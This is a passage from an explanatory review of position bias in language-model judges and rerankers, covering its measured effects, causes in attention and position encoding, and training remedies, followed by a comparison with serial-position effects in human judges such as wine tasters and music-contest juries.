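H moves from last place to first. G stays in seventh place after a single mistake because no later window includes that position. A document can keep moving up only if it ranks among the top w − s in its window, which here means the top two.

With 100 documents, a window of 20 and a step of 10, the judge needs nine calls. A document that starts in 95th place must rank in the top ten in each of the first eight calls to reach the ninth, which can place it first. If it has a 95% chance of succeeding at each of those eight steps, independently of the others, it reaches the final call only 66% of the time. A document that starts in fifth place is judged only in the final call.

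The windows also interact with the judge's position bias. A document that has just moved up is always in the back part of the next window, behind documents that the judge has not read yet. In the table, H is third in the prompt in both the second and the third call. With a window of 20 and a step of 10, a climbing document is in places 11 to 20 of the prompt each time. This puts it at a disadvantage if the judge favours the front, like the rerankers that Qiao and colleagues tested, but would help it if the judge favoured the end.

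Qiao and colleagues describe another way the search system's order affects the final ranking. Rerankers sometimes leave documents out, and a common repair is to add the missing ones at the bottom in the search system's order.

Tang and colleagues compared the windows with a single call on the top 20 documents, using GPT-4 on two standard test sets. The scores below rate the top ten places in each ranking out of 100, and the averaged results combine the rankings from 20 shuffled orders. The search system was SPLADE++, a strong one.

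| Method | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Single call, top 20 | 73.2 | 72.0 |
| Windows, top 100 | 74.6 | 70.8 |
| Single call, top 20, averaged | 76.9 | 78.5 |
| Windows, top 100, averaged | 76.0 | 75.1 |

Without averaging, a single call on the top 20 documents scored higher on one test set, and the windows covering all 100 scored higher on the other. With averaging, the single call scored higher on both, although it never saw the other 80 documents. Tang and colleagues suspect flaws in the windowing. When the documents came from BM25, an older search method based on matching words, the windows did far better, scoring 75.0 against 60.9 on the first test set without averaging. A single call on 20 documents can't move up a good document that the search system ranked 40th.

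A judge that favours the front of a list also scores better when the list is already sorted, because it can do well by leaving the order mostly unchanged. When Qiao and colleagues shuffled the search results first, the average score of the reranker First fell from 51.6 to 49.8 over ten test sets, and that of RankZephyr from 51.1 to 49.8. Du and Liu exploited this tendency by having another system move likely matches to the front before the judge read the résumés. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right résumé's rank. ChatGLM3-6B rose from 0.23 to 0.39 and GLM-4-Plus from 0.78 to 0.79. Most of ChatGLM3-6B's gain came from the system that sorted the list, not from better judging by the model.

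All the evidence on windows comes from reranking. In best-of-n selection, the candidates usually arrive in no meaningful order and often fit into one prompt, so this evidence applies only if a system sorts them by an earlier score or splits a long list into overlapping parts.

### No fixed direction

The same model can favour different positions in different tests, so a developer can't rely on measuring its preference once and correcting for it. In multiple-choice questions with five options, *SCOPE* found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option, but Yin and colleagues found that it preferred the middle of three résumés at most quality levels. Claude 3 Haiku favoured the fourth or last of five options in *SCOPE*, but Yin and colleagues saw it lean towards the first when all the candidates were good. GPT-3.5-Turbo also favoured the fourth or last of five options, although *SCOPE* lists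 the ChatGPT models as favouring the first when there were four.

An apparent preference for a position can also be a preference for a label. Du and Liu fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B on lists of résumés labelled with letters. The tuned model did very well when the right résumé was first, where it was always labelled A. When Du and Liu shuffled the letters, so that the first résumé might be labelled J or M, the first position became one of the model's weaker ones. The model had learned to associate letters with positions, and it did best with A in first place, D in fourth and G in seventh.

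A preference for low numbers does not always explain why models favour early candidates. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on lists of numbered candidates, then reversed the numbering so that the earliest candidates had the highest numbers. The models still preferred the early candidates, so position mattered more than number.

The favoured position therefore depends on the model, the task, the labels, the length of the list and the quality of the candidates. To find it, a developer has to measure it on the kind of list the judge will be given.

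### Longer lists

The evidence that order matters more in longer lists is better, at least for small models. Lin and colleagues asked models to find the one correct candidate among 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 160. As the lists grew, the models' choices moved towards the front, although the correct candidate was equally likely to stand anywhere. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 candidates, a model without position bias would make 20% of its choices in each fifth of the list. The actual shares, as rounded percentages, were these:

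| Model | Places 1–32 | 33–64 | 65–96 | 97–128 | 129–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 69 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81 | 13 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46 | 19 | 14 | 14 | 9 |

Part of this growth results from lower accuracy. Phi-4-mini chose correctly on 85% of the lists of five. The correct candidate stood first in 20% of those lists, so the first place could have received at most 35% of the model's choices, even if the model had picked it in every error. With 160 candidates the model was right only 9% of the time, so position could affect far more of its choices. The share of early choices would have risen even if, at every list length, the model had defaulted to the front whenever it could not identify the correct candidate.

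Lin and colleagues also kept the wrong candidates fixed and moved only the correct one. Llama-3.1-8B chose it less often when it came later in the list, and the drop was larger in longer lists. The model's preference may get stronger as the list grows, or the model may rely on it more often. The difference matters little to a developer, because in both cases a good candidate near the end of a long list has a poor chance of being chosen.

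The number of candidates seems to matter more than the length of the text. When Lin and colleagues added 7,520 tokens of irrelevant filler to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 1.5 points at finding the right passage and fell by 8.5 points at medical diagnosis. Going from 5 to 160 candidates on the passage task lowered the same model's accuracy by 33 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the filler was only about half as long as a prompt with 160 passages, and a model can skip filler but has to compare candidates.

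*Reducing Selection Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that models generally favoured the start and end of a list over the middle more strongly as the list became longer. Claude-instant-1.2, an early Anthropic model, was an exception. It avoided the first position in short lists and favoured the third, increasingly so as lists became longer.

There is much less evidence for strong models. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on the diagnosis task, where its accuracy fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. They report only its accuracy, not which positions it chose, so position may explain much of the decline or none of it. Roy and colleagues used models from 2026 but tested them only on lists of four. The candidates in the long lists were also short, roughly 10 to 120 tokens each. None of these studies varied the position of whole answers, such as proofs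 or reports, in a long list given to a strong current judge, so any claim about which position such a judge would favour is a guess.

### Close candidates

The best candidates in a longer list also tend to be closer in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, the average gap between the best and second-best candidates is 0.73 standard deviations in a list of 4 and 0.48 in a list of 16. A small bonus for a good position is therefore more likely to change the winner in the longer list. Shi and colleagues' results on the quality gap suggest that order matters most among close candidates. If so, the smaller gap alone would make order matter more in long lists.

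When candidates are close, a judge may have no preference and use position to break the tie, or it may have a real preference that a bonus for position sometimes outweighs. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the preferences of language models through forced choices between two outcomes, favours the first explanation. It found that order effects became rarer in larger models, and that averaging a model's choices over both orders gave better predictions of its other choices. The paper concludes that models have learned to express indifference by always choosing the same slot. But averaging cancels a position bonus in both cases, so it would improve the predictions under either explanation.

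Yin and colleagues tried to distinguish a judge with no preference from one whose preference is hidden by position bias. For example, a judge might score A at 5.0 and B at 5.1, then add 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without randomness it always picks the first candidate, so A and B win once each over the two orders and the judge looks indifferent. If uniform random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 is added to the first candidate's score, A wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and B wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. Over both orders, B wins 62.5% of the calls, which reveals the judge's preference for B.

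The test on colour pairs raised the temperature from zero to one. At temperature zero, all three models had picked the same slot at least 98% of the time in every pair. At temperature one, 8 of the 12 combinations of model and quality level showed a significant preference for one colour. In those cases position did more than break ties, because at temperature zero it had led the model to choose the less preferred colour in one of the two orders. The test used only closely matched pairs, so it doesn't show how large a difference in quality position can override.

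Other results show that position can matter even when the candidates differ clearly in quality. In Du and Liu's test, a recruiter had approved the right résumé and the other 14 were random, yet GLM-4-Plus still found it less reliably in the middle of the list. Position also mattered in Lin and colleagues' tasks, where only one candidate was correct. In these cases, as in the close ones, the judge has only a weak preference of its own. This may be because the candidates are nearly equal, because the judge lacks the skill to tell them apart, as with ChatGLM3-6B, or because the list is too long to compare properly. All three can apply at once in best-of-n selection on a hard problem, since the answers come from one model, the judge may not be able to solve the problem itself, and developers generate more candidates because good ones are rare.

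## Why does order affect a language model, and can training remove the effect?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) that only two things can make a language model favor a candidate because of its position: the rule about which parts of the text the model can use when it processes a token, and the information about each token's position. Every other operation treats a token the same way wherever it appears. Training determines how much these two things matter and which positions they favor.

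### Reading from front to back

A language model processes each token using information from other tokens, through an operation called attention. In nearly all current models, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier text. A judge that reads candidates A, B and C in that order therefore processes A without information from the other two, B with information from A, and C with information from both. Only the text after the last candidate, where the judge writes its verdict, can draw on all three in full. Moving A to the end changes how the model represents every candidate.

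The same rule gives early text extra influence. Each attention layer works on the output of the layer before it, so the first token influences the last token both directly and through every token in between. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

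Real models don't go that far. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that each layer also carries a token's existing content forward and adds the result of attention to it. This step, which the proof leaves out, preserves the influence of recent tokens. The table shows both effects in a text of three tokens, assuming each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. It gives each token's influence on the last position, first with attention alone and then with half of each token's content passing through every layer unchanged.

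| Layers | Attention alone | Half carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With attention alone, the first token's 61% in the second row is the sum of 1/3 directly, 1/6 through the second token, and 1/9 through the third. With half carried forward, the middle token has the least influence after both two and three layers, the same U-shaped pattern that some tests find in long lists.

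Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with the measured influence of tokens in 30 model-dataset pairs. The average mismatch was 0.09, against 0.62 for the account based on attention alone. But they took the attention patterns and mixing strengths from trained models, so the close match doesn't show how much of the pattern of influence the architecture would produce without training. Influence also differs from preference, since a judge can draw heavily on the first candidate and conclude that it is bad.

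Position encoding is the second source of order effects. Most models rotate each token's internal representation by an angle proportional to its position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are and tends to weaken with distance. This favours candidates near the end of the prompt, close to where the judge answers. Wu and colleagues tested both effects by training small networks to find which of eight labelled items matched a target. Deeper networks favoured early items more strongly, and position encodings that weaken attention with distance reduced this preference. Because the correct item was equally likely to be in any position in the training data, the architecture must have caused the bias, at least in networks this small.

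A model with these two mechanisms doesn't have to depend on order. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering did almost equally well wherever the relevant information appeared. Reasoning changes neither the attention rule nor the encoding. A plausible conjecture is that it helps because it comes after all the candidates and can refer back to each of them.

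In trained judges, much of the position bias depends on a few attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 41 judges and disabled the heads that contributed most to the bias. This cut the bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for heads picked at random. Disabling heads picked on one benchmark also cut the bias on others by 51%. The experiment doesn't explain why training produced such heads.

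### Training lists with the best items first

Rerankers usually train on lists that a search system has already sorted, so they can learn to favour passages near the front. Qiao and colleagues found that relevant passages cluster near the front in MS MARCO, a large collection of web searches. To measure the effect, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different versions of the lists. The model trained on the original order scored 50.2 out of 100 over ten test sets when the test passages kept the search system's order, and 40.3 when they were shuffled. Randomly shuffling the training lists cut this loss from 9.9 points to 1.8, so training order was the main cause of the bias in that reranker.

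For general-purpose judges, the same explanation is a guess. Writers often put important things first or last, and a model may learn to expect that, but testing this would require training large models on reordered text. Wu and colleagues showed that it could happen in small networks. When the correct item always came first or last in training, two-layer networks with position encodings later did worst on items in the middle. This U-shaped pattern did not appear when the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere. That result seems to conflict with the theory of Herasimchyk and colleagues, in which the architecture alone can produce a U-shape, though two layers may be too few to settle the matter.

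### Telling a label from a place

A judge names its choice by a label such as "A" or "1", and it may be more likely to write some labels than others whatever they refer to. In an ordinary list A always comes first, so a liking for the letter looks just like a liking for the place. Moving labels and contents independently separates them. Here are some invented success rates for a judge that has to find the one good candidate:

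| Place of the good candidate | Labelled A | Labelled C |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% |
| Third | 70% | 40% |

The label A adds 30 points in either position, and being first adds 10 points with either label. A test with fixed labels would produce only the 80% and 40% figures, and the whole 40-point gap would look like an effect of position.

Du and Liu adapted this idea to lists of 15 résumés, where trying every combination of place and label is impossible. To measure the effect of place, they put the right résumé in place *j* and shuffled the letters A to O across the list, with a new shuffle for each job. Over many jobs, every letter appears about equally often in every place, so differences between places can't come from the letters. To measure the effect of a label *d*, they gave it to the right résumé and labelled the other 14 with the lowercase letters a to n in a fixed order.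 They then moved the right résumé through all 15 places and averaged:

preference for *d* = (1/15) × Σⱼ score(*d*, *j*)

Here score(*d*, *j*) is the model's success at finding the right résumé when that résumé has label *d* and is in place *j*. The other résumés have lowercase labels, so the rest of the list stays the same when *d* changes. Swapping A and C would change two labels at once. One weakness is that the right résumé always has the only capital letter, which may make it stand out. This affects all the capitals alike, so comparisons between them are still fair, but the scores may not apply to an ordinary list.

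The letter A explained most of their fine-tuned model's apparent preference for the first position, but position also had an effect. With the letters shuffled, the model's mean reciprocal rank still differed by 0.21 between its best and worst positions. Other judges favour early candidates whatever the labels are, as Lin and colleagues showed by reversing the numbering. When Seo replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to order, the small image judge still picked the first picture in 51.8% of calls, slightly more than with letters.

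A developer who can see the probability of each label can try to correct for the effects of label and position together. Du and Liu averaged each label's probability over 100 lists, then divided the probabilities in each new list by these averages. If A gets 20% on average and B gets 10%, a list in which A gets 30% and B gets 20% gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 2, so B ranks first. This correction raised the fine-tuned model's mean reciprocal rank from 0.77 to 0.82 but left the original model's at 0.23. It assumes that the model's bias toward a label is the same whichever candidate has it.

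Sometimes an order effect comes from the software that sorts the model's scores. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 score several answers in one prompt. They used the scores to select a preferred and a rejected answer, the kind of pair that developers use to train other models. Nearly half of all possible pairs of answers had tied scores. When the sorting software left tied answers in prompt order, two shuffles of the same answers led to a different preferred or rejected answer 85% of the time. A tie-break that ignored prompt order cut this to 49% without any change to the judge.

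### Shuffling the training lists and penalising disagreement

The oldest remedy that changes the model is to shuffle the training lists. RankVicuna, an open reranker, was trained this way in 2023. Shuffling adds no computation when the model is in use. But although the training includes different orders, it does not directly compare the model's rankings of the same list in two orders.

Chao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Make Large Language Model a Better Ranker*, added such a comparison. During training, the model receives a list in its original order and in a shuffled one, and a penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outputs, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank 25 films by a user's likely ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten, their model scored 0.693 in a single call, compared with 0.620 for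 one call without their training and 0.703 for an average over five orders. A single call took about a quarter of a second, and the average over five orders took 1.4 seconds. The training also included a second objective that rewards good rankings, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the penalty. The scores measure ranking quality, not how often the ranking changes.

Frohmann and colleagues measured both, with a model that gives each candidate a score. For each candidate, their training loss is

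(s₁ − y)² + λ × ½[(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²]

where y is the target score, s₁ and s₂ are the model's scores in two different orders, s̄ is their average and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a candidate scores 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the average is 0.7 and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.01. The first term is essential, because a model that gave every candidate the same score would be perfectly consistent and useless.

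The paper compares several methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using the same training data. The training targets came from the model's own scores before this training, so the gains can't come from a stronger teacher. The table shows results for reranking passages and for reranking answers. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, based on the top ten passages in the first task and only the top answer in the second. "Reversed" is the share of candidate pairs whose ranking flips between two shuffles of the input.

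| Method | Passages: quality | Passages: reversed | Answers: quality | Answers: reversed | Answers: preferred or rejected changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.370 | 29.8% | 0.655 | 34.5% | 87.7% |
| Adjusted probabilities, no training | 0.372 | 29.3% | 0.657 | 33.8% | 87.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.449 | 20.9% | 0.684 | 33.3% | 86.9% |
| Shuffled lists | 0.455 | 12.9% | 0.696 | 22.3% | 70.7% |
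| Inverse propensity weighting, adapted | 0.454 | 12.8% | 0.694 | 22.8% | 71.8% |
| Penalty for disagreement | 0.459 | 8.3% | 0.701 | 20.1% | 66.1% |

On passages, training on shuffled lists produced about two thirds of the gain in consistency over plain fine-tuning, and the penalty added the rest. The penalty helped less on answers, which are closer to best-of-n selection. Even the most consistent trained model changed its preferred or rejected answer in two thirds of comparisons between orders. The original model did slightly better than that when Frohmann and colleagues averaged its scores over ten orders, which took ten times as much computation per list.

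The penalty roughly doubles the computation in each training step because the model has to process every list twice. Training the main passage model took about 90 GPU-hours. On all 12 base models tested, the penalty gave more consistent results than training on scores averaged over ten orders, so its advantage isn't limited to Qwen3-4B.

### Giving neglected positions more weight

Another approach keeps the usual training objective but makes mistakes in neglected positions count for more. Qiao and colleagues first measured the bias of an existing reranker. They took 3,000 searches with 20 passages each, shuffled each list ten times and counted how often a passage in prompt place *p* ended up at rank *r*. The share of all passages that made this move is the propensity ω(p, r). For a passage *a* that should rank above a passage *b*, the training loss is then

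log(1 + e^(s_b − s_a)) / [(r_a + r_b) × ω(p_a, r_a) × ω(p_b, r_b)]

where s is the model's score for a passage, r its correct rank and p its place in the prompt. The numerator is large when the model scores the worse passage higher. Dividing by the propensities raises the weight of moves that the model rarely makes.

Suppose a model ranks shuffled lists of two candidates and puts the candidate listed first on top twice as often as the one listed second. In six lists, the candidate listed first wins four times and the candidate listed second wins twice. Those lists contain twelve candidates. Four go from place 1 to rank 1 and four from place 2 to rank 2, so each of these moves has a propensity of 4/12 = 1/3. Two go from place 1 to rank 2 and two from place 2 to rank 1, so each of these moves has a propensity of 2/12 = 1/6.

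| Place of the better candidate | Propensities | Weight on a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1 / (3 × 1/3 × 1/3) = 3 |
| Second | 1/6 and 1/6 | 1 / (3 × 1/6 × 1/6) = 12 |

The two-to-one preference becomes a four-to-one weighting because both candidates contribute a factor. It isn't obvious that four is the right number. Inverse propensity weighting comes from research on search clicks, where it corrects for good results that users never saw and so never clicked. Here GPT-4 had labelled the training lists, so there were no unseen results to correct for, and the weights instead offset the model's bias.

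Qiao and colleagues combined the weighting with a more even way of shuffling, which splits each shuffled list into groups and rotates them through the prompt. The combination scored 52.4 with the search system's order and 52.0 with shuffled passages, compared with 51.6 and 49.8 for random shuffling. But either change alone did nearly as well as both together. Rotation without weighting scored 51.9 on both, and weighting without rotation scored 52.5 and 51.9. In the table above, the weighting (which Frohmann and colleagues had to adapt to their scoring method) did no better than ordinary shuffling, so the evidence for the weighting itself is weak.

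Training took about seven hours on four GPUs, and estimating the propensities required 30,000 shuffled lists. The model needs no extra calls when ranking. When the relevant passage was already in one of the first three places, the model ranked slightly worse than RankZephyr, a reranker trained with random shuffling.

### Hiding the order from the model

All these methods leave the model with access to the order. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, instead block both ways that order can affect the scores. In their reranker, each candidate's tokens can attend to the instructions, the user's history and the candidate itself, but not to other candidates. Every candidate also gets the same position numbers, as if it came directly after the history. A candidate's score is the average log-probability that the model gives to its text. They compared this design with ordinary fine-tuning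 on lists of 25 items. They again measured quality over the top ten, and they measured consistency as the Kendall correlation between rankings from different orders.

| Model and items | Quality, ordinary | Quality, order hidden | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, order hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, films | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, books | 0.411 | 0.387 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
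| Mistral-7B, films | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B, books | 0.462 | 0.417 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Fewer than 1% of pairs still reverse when the order changes. The scores shouldn't depend on order, so these reversals probably come from rounding errors between nearly equal candidates. Removing the order effect lowers quality by 2% to 10%.

Removing one part of the design at a time shows that order affects the model more through attention between candidates than through position numbers. With Llama-3.2-3B on films, blocking attention between candidates gave a consistency of 0.92 even with ordinary position numbers. Shared position numbers without the block gave 0.54, and quality collapsed. Du and Liu found something similar with résumés. When they gave each résumé the same starting position but let résumés attend to one another freely, the model did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.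 This is probably because a model can't keep two candidates apart when their words share position numbers.

A judge of this kind scores each candidate using only that candidate and the shared context, as in pointwise judging, so it no longer compares candidates. The list matters only during training. The effect on quality depends on the task. When Frohmann and colleagues let their trained model see the other candidates, quality rose by 0.043 for finding passages that answer a question but didn't measurably change for passage relevance. For ranking answers, seeing the other candidates helped on some collections and hurt on at least one.

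Wang and colleagues developed a method that removes the effect of order while still letting the model compare candidates. It needs no training. Candidates attend to one another in both directions, and the method processes each one as if it were last in the list, with the others arranged by their relevance to it. Wang and colleagues proved that the output can't depend on the order in the prompt. On pairs of answers to reasoning problems, the method raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 78.9% to 87.6%. It raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama-3-8B from 65.3% to 73.4%, while one method that blocks attention between the answers lowered it to 56.5%, so comparison clearly helped there. Over all the pairs in the benchmark, the gains were smaller, between 0.6 and 5.1 points for most models, and one model lost 1.1 points.

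The method took about twice as long as an ordinary call for two answers and eight times as long for question answering with 20 documents. Average accuracy on that question answering task fell by 2 points. Wang and colleagues tested judging only on pairs, so how well the method works for choosing among many whole answers is unknown.

Du and Liu's compromise lets the first ten tokens of each résumé attend to the whole prompt, while the rest attend only to their own résumé. Each résumé's position numbers start directly after the job posting. During training, labels are drawn at random from a large set, so the model can't learn to link a letter with a position in the list. With the letters shuffled, the gap in mean reciprocal rank between the best and worst positions fell from 0.21 to 0.01. The model ranked the right résumé first in 80% of lists, up from 70% with ordinary fine-tuning. The design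 improved both quality and consistency, but finding one right résumé among random ones requires less fine comparison than best-of-n selection.

### Access and scale

Nearly all these remedies require the model's weights, and the correction for labels requires its token probabilities. Breaking ties sensibly is the only one available to a developer who uses a commercial judge through an interface that returns only text.

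The training methods have also been tested mainly on small open models, mostly with 3 to 7 billion parameters and at most 32 billion. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* found more severe bias in models below 32 billion parameters and much less in larger models and models that reason at length. A large reasoning judge may therefore gain little from such training. It may still need some correction, since several large models from 2026 favoured late résumés in lists of only four, but none of these training studies tested its method on a large reasoning judge.

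## Do people who judge many candidates show the same effects?

People's choices also depend on order, and the favoured position again varies. Some studies find an advantage for the first candidate, some for the last and a few for both. The effect is harder to isolate in people because many of the candidates they judge are performers. A pianist may play better or worse on another evening, whereas an answer can be moved within a prompt without changing its wording.

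### The same wine in every glass

Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009), in *Order in Choice: Effects of Serial Position on Preferences*, tested for order effects using identical candidates. They told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste a series of local wines, gave them two, three, four or five samples with about 25 seconds for each, and asked at the end for their favourite. Each person's samples were all the same wine, so without an order effect people would have chosen each position about equally often.

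Of the 32 people who tasted two samples, 22 preferred the first. In the longer sequences, tasters also chose the first sample more often than the second or third. With four or five samples, they also chose the last one more often than the two or three before it. This advantage for the last sample appeared only among the 69 tasters who scored higher on a wine expertise questionnaire. The other 73 mainly favoured the first sample, though in that group the result was statistically significant only for sequences of five.

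Mantonakis and colleagues suggest that both advantages arise because a taster keeps a current favourite and compares each new wine with it. Suppose the new wine wins 30% of the time. The first wine must win every comparison to remain the favourite, while the last has to win only one. With n wines, the first ends up as the favourite with probability 0.7ⁿ⁻¹, and the wine in any later place k with probability 0.3 × 0.7ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

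| Samples | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

A single habit can therefore favour the first of two wines and both ends of a list of four. The less knowledgeable tasters may have been less persistent in comparing the wines, which would explain why they showed no late advantage. The model fits the data better if a wine that becomes the favourite late is harder to beat, with a 75% chance of surviving each comparison for the third wine and 80% for the fourth. But Mantonakis and colleagues chose these numbers to match the data, so the close fit is only weak evidence for the model. The model also predicts a small late advantage with three wines, but the tasters showed none.

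The wines were identical, so the experiment shows how people choose when the options don't differ in quality, but not how large a difference in quality the effect of order could outweigh.

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, also found that people choosing quickly between two options favoured the first. This held for consumer goods and even for criminals, so being first helped bad options as well as good ones. Language models seem to differ, since the position they favoured in tests by Yin and colleagues depended on how good the candidates were.

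Studies of tastings outside the laboratory have found advantages for both the first and the last candidate. In *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025) found that the expert judges on *The Great British Bake Off*, a television contest in which some dishes are tasted blind, favoured the first dish. Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues (2018) used records of 136 whisky tastings with seven whiskies each. Tasters rated the last whisky highest and voted it their favourite more often than the others. The whisky result is weaker evidence of an order effect because whoever chose the running order may have kept a special bottle for the end.

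A ballot is closer to a listwise prompt than a tasting is, because the voter can see all the names at once. Miller and Krosnick (1998) studied election results and concluded that names listed early have an advantage. Mantonakis and colleagues cite two explanations from that work. Voters may pay less attention further down the list, or they may settle for the first acceptable name. Neither explanation carries over directly to a language model, which processes the whole list before it answers, so a model could favour the first name for a different reason than a voter does.

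### Contests that draw lots for the order

The Queen Elisabeth Competition in Belgium attracts about 40 violinists or 85 pianists each time, and the finalists play with an orchestra over several days. *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) found that musicians who appeared first were less likely to rank near the top, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. The effect was stronger for pianists than for violinists. *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) analysed all the piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 and found that musicians ranked better on average if they played later in the final week, or later on a given day. The two studies cover many of the same contests, so they do not independently confirm each other.

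The competition assigns the playing order at random, so better musicians playing later can't explain a link between order and rank. In *Expert opinion and compensation*, Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003) studied eleven consecutive piano competitions and found that the order did affect the ranking. They used this effect to test whether a high rank helps a pianist's career or whether good pianists would have succeeded anyway. A random order can't change a pianist's talent, so if a lucky position improves both her rank and her later career, the rank itself must have helped.

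A random draw makes early and late players equally talented on average, but it doesn't make them equally rested or nervous, so it doesn't show that the judges caused the effect. Flôres and Ginsburgh attribute the result partly to how the competition is organised. In best-of-n selection, a candidate stays the same wherever it is placed, so only the part of the contest effect caused by the judges is relevant, and these studies don't separate it.

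In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that later performers did better in both the Eurovision Song Contest and figure skating. Skating judges score each performance as it ends, while Eurovision juries give their final scores after the last song. Juries that wait until the end might remember the first and last songs best, as people do with lists of words, and favour them. But according to Discover's *and the last shall be first*, later performers had an advantage under both procedures, so memory alone doesn't explain it. The article also notes that people may simply perform better when they go last.

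Dean's *Important Eurovision research* quotes a 13% chance of winning for the contestant who performed last and 6% for the one who performed first, between 1957 and 2003. If these are shares of the 47 contests, they amount to about six wins against three, too small a difference to prove much. Scores are better evidence than wins because every contestant has one, and later performers generally scored higher too.

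Figure skaters who drew a late starting place in the first round received better scores in that round and in the next one. The first round is the fair test because its order is drawn at random. In the second round, skaters who did better in the first perform later, so scores would rise with starting place even if every judge were perfect. A late draw can therefore help twice, since a higher first-round score also earns a later place in the second round.

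Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) point out in *Serial-Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that coaches in team gymnastics choose the order and send their best performer out last. A rise in scores from first to last is therefore weak evidence that order affects the judges. Rotthoff (2015) looked for an order bias in elite gymnastics and reported none.

Unkelbach and Memmert explain the advantage of appearing late without appealing to memory. A judge who has seen only one or two performances doesn't yet know what deserves a nine, and so avoids extreme scores. An excellent early performer gets a seven instead of a nine, and a poor one gets a five instead of a three. Appearing early therefore hurts good candidates and helps bad ones. If the same applies to choosing a winner, people should favour later candidates when all are good and earlier ones when all are weak. Yin and colleagues generally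 saw the opposite in language models. The comparison is loose because the explanation concerns judges who score candidates one at a time, whereas the models chose from a complete list.

### Judging after each item or only at the end

In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed that order effects depend on when people form their judgement. Their belief-adjustment model describes how an opinion about a claim changes as evidence for and against it arrives. The opinion S lies between 0 and 1, and each piece of evidence has a strength x between −1 and +1. After piece k, the opinion is

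Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ × xₖ

The weight wₖ is proportional to how far the opinion can still move. For evidence in favour, that is 1 − Sₖ₋₁, the distance to the top of the scale. For evidence against, it is Sₖ₋₁, the distance to the bottom. In this example the weights equal those distances, the opinion starts at 0.5, and the two pieces of evidence have strengths +0.6 and −0.6.

| Order | After the first piece | After the second piece |
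|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The same two pieces of evidence lead to an opinion of 0.32 or 0.68 depending on their order, and the later piece has more influence in both cases. The first piece moves the opinion towards one end of the scale, which leaves the second more room to move it back.

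People who judge only at the end combine the evidence first and adjust their opinion once. In the example, the two pieces cancel out and the opinion stays at 0.5 in either order. If attention fades, so that the first piece gets 60% of the weight and the second gets 40%, the combined strength is +0.12 when the positive piece comes first and −0.12 when the negative piece does. The opinion then ends at 0.56 or 0.44, a small advantage for the first piece.

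For short, simple tasks, Hogarth and Einhorn predicted recency when people judge after each item and primacy when they judge at the end. For complex tasks they predicted recency in both cases, because people who can't hold all the evidence in mind update their judgment item by item even when not asked to.

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, tested order effects with a criminal case. They gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence. Some people gave a probability of guilt after every piece, and the others gave one only after each set of four. Those who judged every piece ended at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Those who judged each set as a whole showed no significant difference between orders, although the model predicts recency for a complex task like this. In a second study, 93 people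 judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. They ended at 61% when the prosecution came last and 55% when the defence did. This difference was not significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a six-point gap.

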